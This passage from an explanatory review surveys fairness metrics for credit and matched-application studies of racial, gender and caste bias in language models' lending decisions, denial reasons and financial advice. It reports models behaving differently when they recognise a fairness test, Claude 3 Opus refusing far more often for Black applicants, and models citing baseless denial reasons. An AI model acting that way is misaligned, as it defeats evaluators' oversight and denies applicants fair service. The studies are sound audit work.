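Elzayn and colleagues applied six measures to real mortgage lending and reached markedly different conclusions depending on the measure. The gap in denial rates suggests that lenders treated Black applicants worse than white applicants. But among loans made from 2004 to 2021, 8.3% of Black borrowers and 2.3% of white borrowers defaulted within two years. Among borrowers whom one lender had refused and another had approved, Black borrowers also defaulted more often than white borrowers. That does not fit with stricter standards for Black applicants, although it could also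 happen if lenders' models misjudged risk.

Few of these researchers defend strict demographic parity for credit. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever repayment rates differ between groups.

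Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, add that a loan can harm a borrower who defaults, leaving them in debt and making it harder to borrow later. Parity could therefore widen the financial gap between groups by giving one group more loans it cannot repay. They recommend equalised odds, which covers both the mistake of refusing a good borrower and that of lending to someone who will default. They consider predictive parity less suitable because a lender can satisfy it while refusing far more good borrowers in one group, as happens with the calibrated score in the example.

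Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue against equalising error rates. They propose that a lender estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one cutoff to everyone, so that equally risky people get the same decision. If the groups contain different mixes of risk, their error rates will usually differ even though nobody has been treated unfairly. The expanded version, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), concludes that when a rule is built to satisfy one of the popular definitions of fairness, there is typically an available alternative that does better on every goal the decision-maker cares about.

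In this example, the lender would have to approve another 180 good borrowers in B to achieve equal opportunity using the calibrated score. All of them have the low score, and only 40% of low scorers repay, so it would need to approve 450 low scorers in B, of whom 270 would default. It would still refuse all 200 people in A with the same score. Using a separate cutoff for each group would also be disparate treatment if the groups were races.

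Still, under the single cutoff, the lender refuses 240 people in B who would have repaid, because it cannot tell them apart from the 360 low scorers who would not have. Hardt and colleagues argue that equal opportunity shifts the burden of this uncertainty from the applicants to the lender, which then has a reason to collect better information. This is a good reason to measure error rates even if the lender does not equalize them, since a large gap shows where better information would help most.

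The case for a single cutoff also depends on how the lender estimates risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that calibration is a weak safeguard. A bank could score everyone by the average default rate in their neighbourhood and ignore their income and credit history. If both groups defaulted at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores would be calibrated, but the bank would refuse creditworthy minority applicants who lived in riskier areas, much as redlining did.

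Scores that ignore race and gender are often not calibrated either. Elzayn and colleagues found that Black mortgage borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers at every credit score. Coots and colleagues trained a model on about 80,000 personal loans using the lender's own risk factors, without race or gender. The model underestimated default risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women. Adding race and gender fixed the calibration, but a lender could not legally use such a model. Coots and colleagues estimate that it would also have lowered the approval rate for Black applicants by about 3 percentage points. So better calibration can require giving up invariance, and it does not always favour the disadvantaged group.

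### When repayment reflects earlier discrimination

Equal opportunity, equalised odds and calibration all use repayment as the standard for judging a decision. Critics object that repayment rates partly result from discrimination. Elzayn and colleagues note that redlining and racial covenants, which barred people from buying homes because of their race, contributed to today's racial wealth gap. A borrower with no savings or family money is more likely to miss payments after losing a job. If that explains why only 600 people in B would repay, lending decisions based on the perfect predictor would carry the effects of discrimination into the next generation, despite its perfect score on every error-rate measure. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that fairness metrics compare groups without necessarily accounting for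 the bias already in the data.

The usual reply is that a loan the borrower cannot repay does not undo past discrimination and, as Kozodoi and colleagues argue, may leave the borrower worse off. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, but they deny that equalising an error rate is a good way to find those standards.

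This reply is convincing for people who would default on any loan, but less so when default depends on the terms. Someone who falls behind at 7% interest might have kept up at 5%, so a group that lenders have overcharged will look riskier than it is. A lender cannot tell from repayment data what would have happened under better terms, so if it relies on those data, it may mistake the effects of its own past pricing for borrower risk.

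### Passing one test and failing the others

A model can be invariant to an applicant's stated race and still fail every group measure. Suppose a model approves anyone with more than ten years of credit history and ignores everything else, so changing the stated race never changes its decision. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. In A, 600 have a history that long, and 560 of them would repay. In B, 300 do, and 240 of them would repay. The approval ratio is 0.5. The model approves 70% of good borrowers in A and 40% in B, and 20% of defaulters in A and 15% in B. Approved applicants repay 93% of the time in A and 80% in B, so the model fails predictive parity, and its yes-or-no decision is not calibrated if treated as a score.

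A model can also pass every group test even though its decisions depend on applicants' group membership. Take two new groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each. In each group, half apply to buy a home and half to refinance, and 60% of each half would repay. The model approves every home buyer in A and every refinancer in B, and refuses everyone else. In each group, it approves 50% of all applicants, 50% of those who would repay and 50% of those who would default, and 60% of the approved applicants repay. All the group measures are equal, but changing any applicant's group would reverse the decision. The example requires equal repayment rates because, under the impossibility results, an imperfect model like this one could not pass every group test if the rates differed.

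Opposite biases could cancel out in a real model in a less extreme way, for example if it favoured one group at low credit scores and another at high ones. An average gap of zero in a matched-application test could hide the same problem, so testers also need to count how many individual decisions change.

### Counterfactual fairness

Researchers sometimes call an invariance test counterfactual because it shows what the model would have answered if the prompt had named a different group. Counterfactual fairness in the causal sense is stricter because it requires that the decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to the other group and everything that group membership affects had changed accordingly.

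Suppose an applicant from group B has a credit score of 660. An invariance test changes "B" to "A" and leaves the score at 660. A causal test must estimate what the score would have been if the same person had grown up in group A, perhaps with wealthier parents and a cheaper first loan. If it would have been 690, and the lender's minimum is 680, the decision is not counterfactually fair, even though the model's output does not depend on the group label.

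Working out the 690 requires a theory of how group membership affects education, income, savings and credit, and lending records alone cannot establish which theory is right. Hardt and colleagues demonstrated the difficulty with two invented cases. In one, the best predictor of repayment uses the protected characteristic or a close proxy, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it uses only wealth, which differs between groups and directly affects repayment. Only the first looks like profiling, but the scores, groups and repayment outcomes have exactly the same statistical pattern in both cases, so no measure based on those three things could tell them apart.

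*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "counterfactual fairness" more loosely, to mean equal average rates across groups among people who share another trait, such as age. This is demographic parity within a subgroup, and calculating it requires no causal theory.

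## Matched-application tests of credit decisions

A matched-application test checks whether a model's output stays the same when only a protected characteristic, or a proxy for it, changes. Researchers adapted the method from studies of employers, such as a 2004 experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés and varied whether the applicant's name sounded Black or white. The method suits language models even better, because a loan officer would probably notice receiving the same application twice, while a model has no memory of the first copy if the tester sends the two as separate requests.

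### How the test works

The tester writes out a real or invented application as a prompt, then makes a copy with a single change, such as replacing "Race: Black" with "Race: White". They compare the model's two answers and repeat this with hundreds or thousands of other applications.

The main difficulty in studies of human lenders is that applicants may differ in ways the data do not record. In a matched test, both copies of the application describe the same applicant, so a hidden difference in risk cannot explain a difference in the model's answers.

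This advantage depends on giving both groups the same applications. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, report failing to do this in a test of hiring decisions. When they reworded the instructions, applications with Black names appeared to score about 0.4 points lower on a five-point scale than those with white names, because their schedule for assigning names had put more of the Black names on weaker applications. The difference almost disappeared when they compared equally strong applications.

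A regression can separate the effects when a tester varies more than one detail. Bowen and colleagues varied race and credit score, and estimated an equation of this form:

answer = a × credit score + b × Black + loan baseline + error

"Black" is 1 for the copies labelled Black and 0 for those labelled white. The loan baseline, or fixed effect, is a separate number for each loan that absorbs everything its copies share, such as the income and the loan amount, so b is the average difference between the Black and white copies of the same loan. Suppose a model evaluates two loans, each at three credit scores. It approves all three white copies of the first loan but only two of the three Black copies, a gap of 33 percentage points. It approves every copy of the second loan, so the gap is zero. The average gap is 16.7 points, and b is −0.167.

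For yes-or-no answers, researchers often use McNemar's test to check whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. Suppose a model sees 100 applications in two versions, one set in a mostly minority neighbourhood and the other in a mostly white one:

| | White-area version denied | White-area version approved |
|---|---|---|
| Minority-area version denied | 40 | 12 |
| Minority-area version approved | 3 | 45 |

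The model denies 52 of the minority-area versions and 43 of the white-area versions, a gap of 9 points. The two decisions match in 85 pairs, so the gap comes entirely from the other 15, the only pairs McNemar's test uses. In 12 of these, the model denies only the minority-area version, and in 3 it denies only the white-area version. If the neighbourhood had no systematic effect, each of the 15 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time, below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

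Google's Gemma 3 model passed a matched-application test in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026). The test used 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved only the white-named application in 12 pairs and only the Black-named application in 10, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### When the prompt states the applicant's race

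Bowen and colleagues used 1,000 real applications for 30-year mortgages from the 2022 HMDA data. The public data don't include credit scores, so they tested each application with three invented scores: 640, 715 and 790. Combining these with two races gave six prompts per loan, or 6,000 in total. Each prompt listed the loan amount, property value, income, debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios, state and race. They asked the model whether to approve the loan and which interest rate to offer, from 3% to 10% in half-point steps.

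In Experiment 1, run in April 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo was 8.5 percentage points less likely to recommend approval when the applicant was Black. It also suggested interest rates that were 35 basis points higher for Black applicants.

Experiment 2 added Asian and Hispanic applicants, and a version of each application that didn't state race. Compared with that version, identifying the applicant as Black lowered the approval rate by 7.7 percentage points, while identifying the applicant as white raised it by 0.8. Most of the Black-white gap therefore came from worse treatment of Black applicants. Compared with applicants whose race wasn't stated, Hispanic applicants had an approval rate 1.2 points lower and interest rates 12 basis points higher, while Asian applicants had about the same approval rate and slightly lower interest rates. Separate experiments found that 70-year-olds fared somewhat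 worse than 30-year-olds, with interest rates 17 basis points higher, but found no significant difference between men and women.

The Black–white gaps in Experiment 1 were larger for riskier loans. At a credit score of 654, the estimated approval gap was 13.3 points and the interest rate gap was 47 basis points. Bowen and colleagues calculate that a Black borrower with that score and an average-sized loan of $334,000 would pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years than an otherwise identical white borrower. The approval gap also widened to about 15 points for applicants whose debt-to-income ratio was one standard deviation above average.

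The racial gap in approvals was wider for risky applications partly because GPT-4 Turbo approved nearly all the strong ones, which left little room for race to change the decision. The paper's appendix repeats the analysis with a logistic regression, which measures changes in the odds of approval and so partly accounts for this ceiling. Most of the extra penalty for risky applications is then no longer statistically significant. However, a ceiling on approvals cannot explain why the interest rate gap also widened for riskier loans.

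The paper gives both 120 and 52 credit-score points as equivalents of the approval gap. The 120-point figure is for GPT-4 Turbo alone, as Bowen and colleagues also make clear in conference slides from January 2026. A change of one standard deviation in credit score, or 61 points, changed that model's approval rate by 4.3 percentage points, so a gap of 8.5 percentage points is equivalent to 8.5 / 4.3 × 61, or about 120 credit-score points. The 52-point figure is the average of the same calculation across the models in Experiment 3. The equivalents for interest rates are smaller, about 30 credit-score points for GPT-4 Turbo and 22 on average.

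The 120-point figure is high partly because credit scores had little effect on GPT-4 Turbo's approvals. Among white applicants, 61 credit-score points changed the approval rate by only 1.9 percentage points. At that rate, the racial gap would equal about 270 points, more than the whole range of scores tested. The gap in percentage points is easier to interpret because it does not depend on how the model used credit scores.

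Experiment 3 gave the same applications to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta:

| Model | Approval gap against Black applicants (percentage points) | Interest rate gap (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 31.9 | 47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 8.3 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | Not significant | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.5 | 35 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.8 | 24 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.1 | 19 |
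| Llama 3 70b | Not significant | 24 |
| Llama 3 8b | None (approved everyone) | 7 |

All eight models recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, including the three with no significant approval gap. A small difference in treatment may not show up in yes-or-no decisions, because many applications are too strong or too weak for it to change the outcome. It can show up in interest rates because they have more possible values.

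Claude 3 Opus also declined to answer more often for Black applicants. It gave a usable answer for nearly all the white applicants but for only 74% of the Black ones, even after up to ten attempts. When Bowen and colleagues allowed longer replies, the model often wrote that it was uncomfortable giving a recommendation that included race as a factor. The 9.8-point gap covers only the applications it answered. If a lender's software treated a missing answer as a reason for delay or extra review, Black applicants would be further disadvantaged.

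### Names and cities

Lenders are unlikely to state an applicant's race in a prompt, so in Experiment 4 Bowen and colleagues replaced the race label with names that more than 80% of people in an earlier survey had perceived as Black or as white. GPT-4 Turbo was 1.3 percentage points less likely to approve applicants with Black names and suggested rates 10 basis points higher. These gaps were 15% and 29% as large as those for stated race, and they were again larger at lower credit scores.

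In Experiment 5, the researchers compared the cities with the highest and lowest shares of Black residents in each state, among places with more than 50,000 people. The suggested interest rate was 6 basis points higher in the cities with the highest share. The approval gap of 0.3 points was too small to distinguish from zero.

A city is a weak signal of race in much of the country. In Georgia, the two cities were Stonecrest, where 92.3% of residents are Black, and Alpharetta, where 10.3% are. In Montana, they were Great Falls (1.2%) and Bozeman (0.6%). The 6 basis points are an average over all the states, so the effect may be larger where the two cities differ more.

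Names and cities may also suggest things other than race, such as social class or the state of the local economy. The experiments cannot show which of these associations the model used. Whichever it was, the higher rate is hard to justify when the prompt already includes the applicant's income, debts and credit score.

### Neighbourhoods and denial reasons

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the make-up of a neighbourhood affects a model's decisions. They took real 2023 applications for homes in mostly Black, mostly Hispanic or heavily Asian census tracts in California, Texas, New York, Georgia and Illinois. They paired each tract with one in the same metropolitan area that was at least 70% white and had a similar income level. They gave the model each application twice, once with the details of its real tract and once with those of the paired tract. The applicant's income, loan and ratios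 stayed the same.

This produced 8,373 pairs, which they gave to four small models that anyone can download. They analysed the results separately for each of the three minority groups in each of the five states, making 15 comparisons per model. The table shows the results for the baseline prompt, which had no anti-bias instruction. The last column covers only applications that the model denied in both versions.

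| Model | Average gap in denial rates (percentage points) | Comparisons with significantly more denials for the minority area | Comparisons with significantly more reasons per denial for the minority area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 11 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

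The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications when the prompt placed them in Hispanic areas of New York, but 34.0% of the same applications when it placed them in white areas. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of the same model with extra training in finance, had smaller gaps.

Mistral-7B would have come close to passing a test that measured only decisions. In Hispanic areas of New York, it denied 20.9% of applications in both versions. But it averaged 3.47 reasons per denial in the minority-area version and 2.56 in the white-area version. It cited the catch-all reason "other" for 51.3% of the denied minority-area applications and 7.7% of the same applications in white areas. Those percentages come from only about 78 applications, but Mistral-7B also cited "other" significantly more often for minority areas in 11 of the 15 comparisons.

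Extra reasons matter because they tell an applicant what to fix before reapplying. An applicant who receives three may think reapplying is hopeless, and a reason of "other" gives no useful information. A lender that used these outputs in its letters could also violate Regulation B's requirement for specific reasons more often for people in minority areas.

Some of the reasons had no basis in the application. Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral for 39.7% of the denied applications from Hispanic areas of New York, compared with 25.4% for their white-area versions, although the loan-to-value ratio was the same. Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history more often for minority areas in 7 of the 15 comparisons, even though the prompt contained no credit history.

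The models do not seem to have learned these reasons by imitating lenders. Agarwal and colleagues compared each model's reasons with those the real lender gave for the same application. They divided the number of reasons that appeared on both lists by the number that appeared on at least one, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. For three of the models, agreement was usually slightly lower for the minority-area version, although that was the application the lender had seen. Horowitz and colleagues' study of real denials found that lenders cite collateral less often for applicants of colour than for comparable white applicants, whereas the models cited it more often for minority areas.

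The size of these gaps partly reflects the sample Agarwal and colleagues used, which contained only applications that lenders had denied. It therefore included many borderline and weak cases, in which a small influence can change the decision. The comparison within each pair is still fair, but a 20.6-point gap among denied applicants does not imply a gap of that size among all applicants. By contrast, lenders had approved 92% of the applications in Bowen and colleagues' sample.

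The prompt also stated what percentage of the tract's population belonged to minority groups. This is much closer to stating race than an address or a name would be, and a lender would have little reason to include it. The percentage was one of only eight facts in the prompt, which omitted the applicant's credit score, savings and employment history. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood because they had so little other information.

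The two versions differed in the tract's income as well as its minority percentage. The researchers matched tracts to within 10% on income relative to the metropolitan area, but the prompt included the exact figure. If the white tracts tended to be slightly richer, income could explain part of the gap. Such small differences seem unlikely to explain the largest gaps, but the study did not rule this out. A third version of each application, with the white tract's minority percentage and the original tract's income, would separate the two effects.

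### Foreign names on bank statements

Toles and colleagues tested for bias in document checks for which lenders already use language models. They added a deposit, labelled only as an electronic credit from a named person, to an invented bank statement and asked the model which deposits, if any, "could be of foreign origin". They varied only the name on the deposit, using ten common names each in English, Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese.

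Across seven models, the models flagged 15.7% of deposits from people with English names as possibly foreign, compared with 74.0% for the other names. The project page at Columbia University's DAPLab gives 13.3% and 77%, which may come from an earlier version of the paper. The result was even more lopsided for some of the strongest models, as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro never flagged a deposit from a person with an English name.

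Much of the difference came from the writing system. The models flagged 92.4% of deposits from names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, but 52.9% when the researchers spelled the same names in Latin letters. GPT-5.5 flagged 70% of the names in each of the three scripts and none of them in Latin letters. American bank statements normally use Latin letters, so the Latin-letter figures are a better guide to actual use, and they are still high for several models. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged every Arabic, Hindi and Chinese name in Latin letters, compared with 40% of English names.

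The wording of the question makes the result harder to judge. Almost any deposit "could be" of foreign origin, so a model that flags one is not necessarily wrong. But a sender's name is poor evidence of where the money came from, since many people with Chinese or Spanish names live and bank in the United States. A flagged deposit could also lead an underwriter to ask for more paperwork. Borrowers with relatives or employers who have non-English names would then face more questions than other borrowers with the same finances, even if lenders approved both groups at the same rate.

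Toles and colleagues reduced the gap between English and non-English personal names with CRIT, a method that has the model rate its confidence in each flagged transaction from 1 to 5 and discards flags rated below 5. CRIT cut the average gap from 58.3 to 33.1 points and made six of the seven models more accurate overall. GPT-5.5's gap disappeared, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's stayed at 58 points because its flags fell by about as much for English names as for non-English names.

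### Tests of newer models

In a September 2026 study, Vohra and Ravikiran tested lending decisions by five more recent models, two of them open (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) and three commercial (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra). They paired each of 12 invented consumer credit files with 40 names chosen to suggest a race and gender, making 480 applications. In separate requests, each model rated each application from 1 to 5 and decided whether to approve it. The models also ranked applications in groups of four.

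The researchers found no significant difference in approvals by race or gender. In lending, applications with Black names scored 0.045 points higher on the rating scale than those with white names. That difference would be significant on its own, but it was one of 36 comparisons the researchers had planned across lending, hiring and medical triage. With that many comparisons, a few are likely to look significant by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, none of the 36 remained significant.

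This is the best evidence so far that newer models do not penalise applicants for their names, but it has important gaps. The study used only 12 credit files and did not test stated race or neighbourhoods. It also did not cover interest rates, where Bowen and colleagues found the most consistent bias. Its ranking test for lending was too imprecise to detect a penalty of the size that Lukk had earlier found when models ranked requests for charitable aid.

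A model might also behave better when it recognises a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models prompts they had received earlier and asked what each request had been for. When a prompt had listed identical applications under different names, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They never did so for prompts with a single application. But when given a list of possible purposes that included a fairness test, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose that option for 96% of the single applications. It is unclear how often models recognise these tests, but the risk seems lower when they see one application at a time.

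### Why the results differ

The strength of the racial signal explains much of the variation. With the same model and the same loans, Bowen and colleagues found approval gaps of 8.5 points for stated race, 1.3 for names and 0.3 for cities. For Llama-3.1-8B, Agarwal and colleagues found an average gap of 12 points when they stated the neighbourhood's minority percentage, while Tripathy and Buckmann found no gap when they varied only names. Tripathy and Buckmann's prompts also included a credit score, which may have reduced the influence of other details on the decision.

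A small gap in results between names associated with different races can mean that the model ignores race, or that it associates the names with race too weakly to affect its decisions. Vohra and Ravikiran did not check which groups their models associated with the names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a study of medical advice, cites a 14.8-million-prompt experiment by Tonneau and others in which the size and direction of the bias depended on how the prompt signaled race. A lender that has tested only names therefore does not know how its model responds to addresses, dialect or a sender's name on a bank statement.

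The answer format can also affect the results. Tripathy and Buckmann made their models choose between the letters A and B, for approve and deny. This prevents a model from refusing, as Claude 3 Opus did, but it hides small differences unless the tester also examines how strongly the model favoured each letter. They did, and found no racial difference there either. When a model ranks several applications, the order in which they are listed can affect the ranking. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first helped an applicant by 0.11 places, which was at least comparable to any demographic difference they measured in the rankings.

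Many of the models in these studies are old. In their August 2025 paper, Bowen and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024. In November 2026, Agarwal and colleagues published tests of small open models from 2024 and 2025, which are much weaker than the systems a large lender could buy. Toles and colleagues tested models closer to current ones, as did Vohra and Ravikiran. No published matched-application test of lending appears to cover the models that the leading developers released in late 2026.

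A newer model can be more biased than the one it replaced. Among OpenAI's models, the approval gap fell from 31.9 points in the 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to nothing in GPT-4, then rose to 8.5 points in GPT-4 Turbo. Results can also change without a new release. When Bowen and colleagues repeated Experiment 1 in July 2024, three months after the original, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap had grown to 13.5 points and its interest rate gap to 44 basis points. A lender would therefore need to regularly test the model it uses, with its own prompts.

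## Demographic bias in financial advice

A tester can check loan decisions for bias by submitting two copies of an application that differ only in demographic details and seeing whether the model approves both. Financial advice has no single decision to compare. Suppose a man and a woman with the same job and savings each ask a model how to prepare for retirement. The model might give the woman a lower projected income, a shorter planning period, less explanation, or a more cautious tone, or it might suggest a savings account to her and a share fund to him. Any of these differences could leave her worse off. However, the two answers would differ somewhat even if the model ignored gender, because a model rarely writes the same text twice.

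Researchers still use matched prompts, as in tests of credit decisions, but they first have to turn each answer into something they can compare.

### Turning advice into measurements

A tester who compares one answer for a man with one for a woman could easily mistake chance variation for bias. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for written advice and had a second model convert it into amounts to spend, save and invest. When they put the same prompt through the whole process five times, the recommended share of savings in equities (company shares) had a typical standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. When they repeated only the conversion, it was 1.6 points, so most of the variation came from the advice itself.

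To measure which products a model suggests, testers usually count keywords such as "mutual fund" or "fixed deposit". This is easy, but it does not distinguish advice to buy shares from advice to avoid them. Broad keyword lists can also hide differences. For example, Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, counted savings accounts and emergency funds among "safe assets" and found at least one safe asset in practically every answer to both men and women.

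Evaluators can record a planning horizon in months or years and measure level of detail by the number of words, options or specific targets. In one of Mahajan's matched pairs, "long-term" meant three to five years for the man and one to three years for the woman. Word counts alone would have shown almost no difference, since answers averaged 349 words for men and 348 for women.

Tone is the hardest aspect of advice to measure, and researchers often ask another language model to judge it. Mahajan's judge reported biased differences in 94% to 98% of male–female pairs, regardless of the person's education, employment or location. Human reviewers agreed with 97% of a sample of 200 verdicts. But Mahajan gave the judge only pairs that differed in gender. Any two answers about saving will differ in emphasis, and a judge told to look for stereotypes may mistake ordinary variation for stereotyping.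 Giving it two answers to the same prompt would show how often it makes this mistake.

### Amount of information

A 2025 study shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, collected 434 questions that people had posted on Reddit, Quora and MarketWatch, 137 of them about investment. They wrote a male and a female version of each and sent both to four models, the strongest of which was GPT-4 Turbo. They then compared how much information the answers contained, using Shannon entropy:

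H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of the answer's words that are the word x. Entropy is higher when an answer uses many different words about equally often. It measures variety of vocabulary, not the quality of the advice, so "buy shares" and "avoid shares" have the same entropy.

On investment questions, none of the four models showed a significant average difference between answers for men and women in entropy or two other measures of vocabulary. The researchers then ran each question 50 times per gender. Depending on the model and measure, 4% to 16% of the questions showed a significant difference, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

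GPT-4o, acting as judge, however, rated the man's answer as more informative more often than the woman's for all four models. It favored the man's answer in 52% of pairs and the woman's in 42% for GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 77% and 23% for Llama 3, and judged any remaining pairs equal. Prabhune and colleagues conclude that there is no large bias overall, but that individual questions can produce substantial differences, which often cancel out.

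The judge's verdicts are weak evidence for those differences. The published procedure always placed the man's answer first, so a judge that tended to pick the first text would favour men even if the answers had no gender bias. The printed instructions also mistakenly give the same condition, that the first text has more information, for both opposing verdicts. A better procedure would show the judge each pair in both orders and count only the verdicts that did not change with the order.

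### Projected income and savings

Mahajan's benchmark contains 31,734 answers from a single model, GPT-4o. Each prompt contained the same request for advice on behalf of an invented person in India. One set of prompts varied gender, age, education, employment and whether the person lived in a rural or urban area. A second set added the person's district, from a list of 777, and a third added caste. The model gave advice and estimated the person's wealth, monthly income and savings before and after following it.

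The table gives the average estimates in the first set, in rupees.

| | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income before advice | 14,200 | 16,800 | 17.8% |
| Monthly income after advice | 22,300 | 27,800 | 24.5% |
| Savings before advice | 22,800 | 38,600 | 69.0% |
| Savings after advice | 46,400 | 67,400 | 45.0% |

The "before" figures are the model's guesses about people whose finances it did not know, so they reflect its assumptions rather than the effect of its advice. The change from "before" to "after" is more informative. The model projected that advice would raise monthly income by 8,100 rupees for women and 11,000 for men. The gap in savings grew in rupees but shrank as a percentage, so whether the advice appears to widen or narrow it depends on the unit.

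The averages also depend heavily on a minority of profiles with large projected sums. Median savings after advice were 15,000 rupees for both men and women. The income gap was more widespread, as median income after advice was 10,000 rupees for women and 18,000 for men.

Adding the district almost eliminated the average gap in savings, although men's projected income after advice was still 19.4% higher. Mahajan infers that the model relies more on gender when it is not given a person's location. Age is another possible explanation, because everyone in the district set was 25, whereas people in the first set were 18 to 70, with especially large gaps at 70. Among the 25-year-olds in the first set, median total resources before advice (wealth, income and savings combined) were already the same for men and women.

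Caste had a large effect too. India officially recognises three broad disadvantaged categories: Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes. Naming one of them lowered projected total resources after advice by 72,600 to 114,000 rupees, compared with the "General" category. Leaving caste out gave about the same result as "General", so the model's default seems to be a relatively advantaged person.

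### Salaries and prices

Some advice consists of a number that the user may take into a negotiation. Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, tested nine models on 39,150 prompts about starting salaries, pay rises, counter-offers and freelance prices in India's technology sector. Each prompt named one of 87 identities across six axes: caste, religion, region, gender, disability, and urban or rural location. They wrote every prompt in both English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. For two answers a and b that differed only in the identity named, they calculated:

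gap = |a − b| / ((a + b) / 2) × 100

If a model suggests a salary of 900,000 rupees for one person and 1,100,000 for another, the gap is 200,000 / 1,000,000, or 20%. The average gap across the nine models is 20.2%.

| Model | Average gap | English pairs with a gap above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.8% | 19.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 32.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13.5% | 27.1% |
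| GLM 5.1 | 18.5% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.5% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.7% | 49.0% |
| Sarvam 105B | 37.9% | 77.5% |

The formula doesn't include which answer was higher, so erratic changes raise the average as much as consistent favouritism. Nair and colleagues therefore also measured how consistently each model ranked the identities, on a scale from 0 (no agreement between prompts) to 1 (the same ranking every time). Sarvam 105B and DeepSeek V3.2 had large gaps but the least consistent rankings. Claude Opus 4.7 had smaller gaps and the most consistent rankings, at 0.27 in English and 0.34 in Hinglish. A small gap that usually disfavours the same group can harm that group more than a large gap that keeps changing direction.

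The 20.2% figure combines comparisons across several kinds of identity, so it is not an estimate of the gap between men and women. The 30 regional identities form 435 pairs and the 24 caste identities form 276, but the five gender identities form only 10. If every pair counts equally, over 80% of the comparisons concern region or caste and about 1% concern gender. For most models, the largest gaps were between urban and rural users. The direction of the gender gaps varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured men over women, while Kimi K2.5 gave men lower figures than the average across gender identities.

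### How much to invest in shares

The evidence on investment advice is more consistent. Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a “Wo”*, gave 33 models prompts that differed only in the word "man" or "woman". On average, the models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into equity funds. Giving more information about the investor narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Men and women may also ask for advice differently, which a test with identical prompts cannot detect. Choukhmane and colleagues had about 950 Americans write their own requests. They took the 83% that did not reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. GPT-5.2 recommended 1.50 points less in diversified share funds for women's requests with the female label than for men's requests with the male label. The writers' wording accounted for 0.96 points of this gap and the label for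 0.54. Men mentioned stocks more often, while women more often mentioned debt and safe savings products.

Small differences in advice can add up over a lifetime. In a simulation that used the original requests, following the advice given to women left them with about $60,000 (4.1%) less at age 60. Labels stating that the user was Black, Asian or white had no detectable effect. The researchers caution that developers may train models to ignore such explicit labels, so names or dialect could still have an effect.

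*Gender differences in financial advice* analysed records of about 27,000 real meetings and found that human advisers recommended more expensive products to women than to men, so human advice is not a neutral benchmark either.

### Advertisements for loans

Bias can also affect which credit offers people see before they ask for advice. In *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) studied models that judge how well an advertisement matches a search. They paired real loan advertisements with invented searches that mentioned a demographic group.

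GPT-4o rated an advertisement for personal loans of up to $100,000 "good" all ten times when the search referred to males, but only "fair" all ten times when it referred to females. For small loans, the male version got eight "good" ratings and the female version got none. These results show the direction of the bias better than its size, because the researchers selected cases with large differences and altered the published counts for confidentiality.

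A smaller model, Qwen-7B, trained specifically for this task, slightly favoured women. It gave the larger loan a relevance score of 0.930 for "females" and 0.893 for "males". Its scores also depended on how a group was named. For small loans, it gave 0.877 for "Black people", 0.669 for "African Americans" and 0.622 for "White people". The gap between the two names for the same group was larger than the gap between "African Americans" and "White people", so a tester who used only one phrase for each group could badly misjudge the racial gap.

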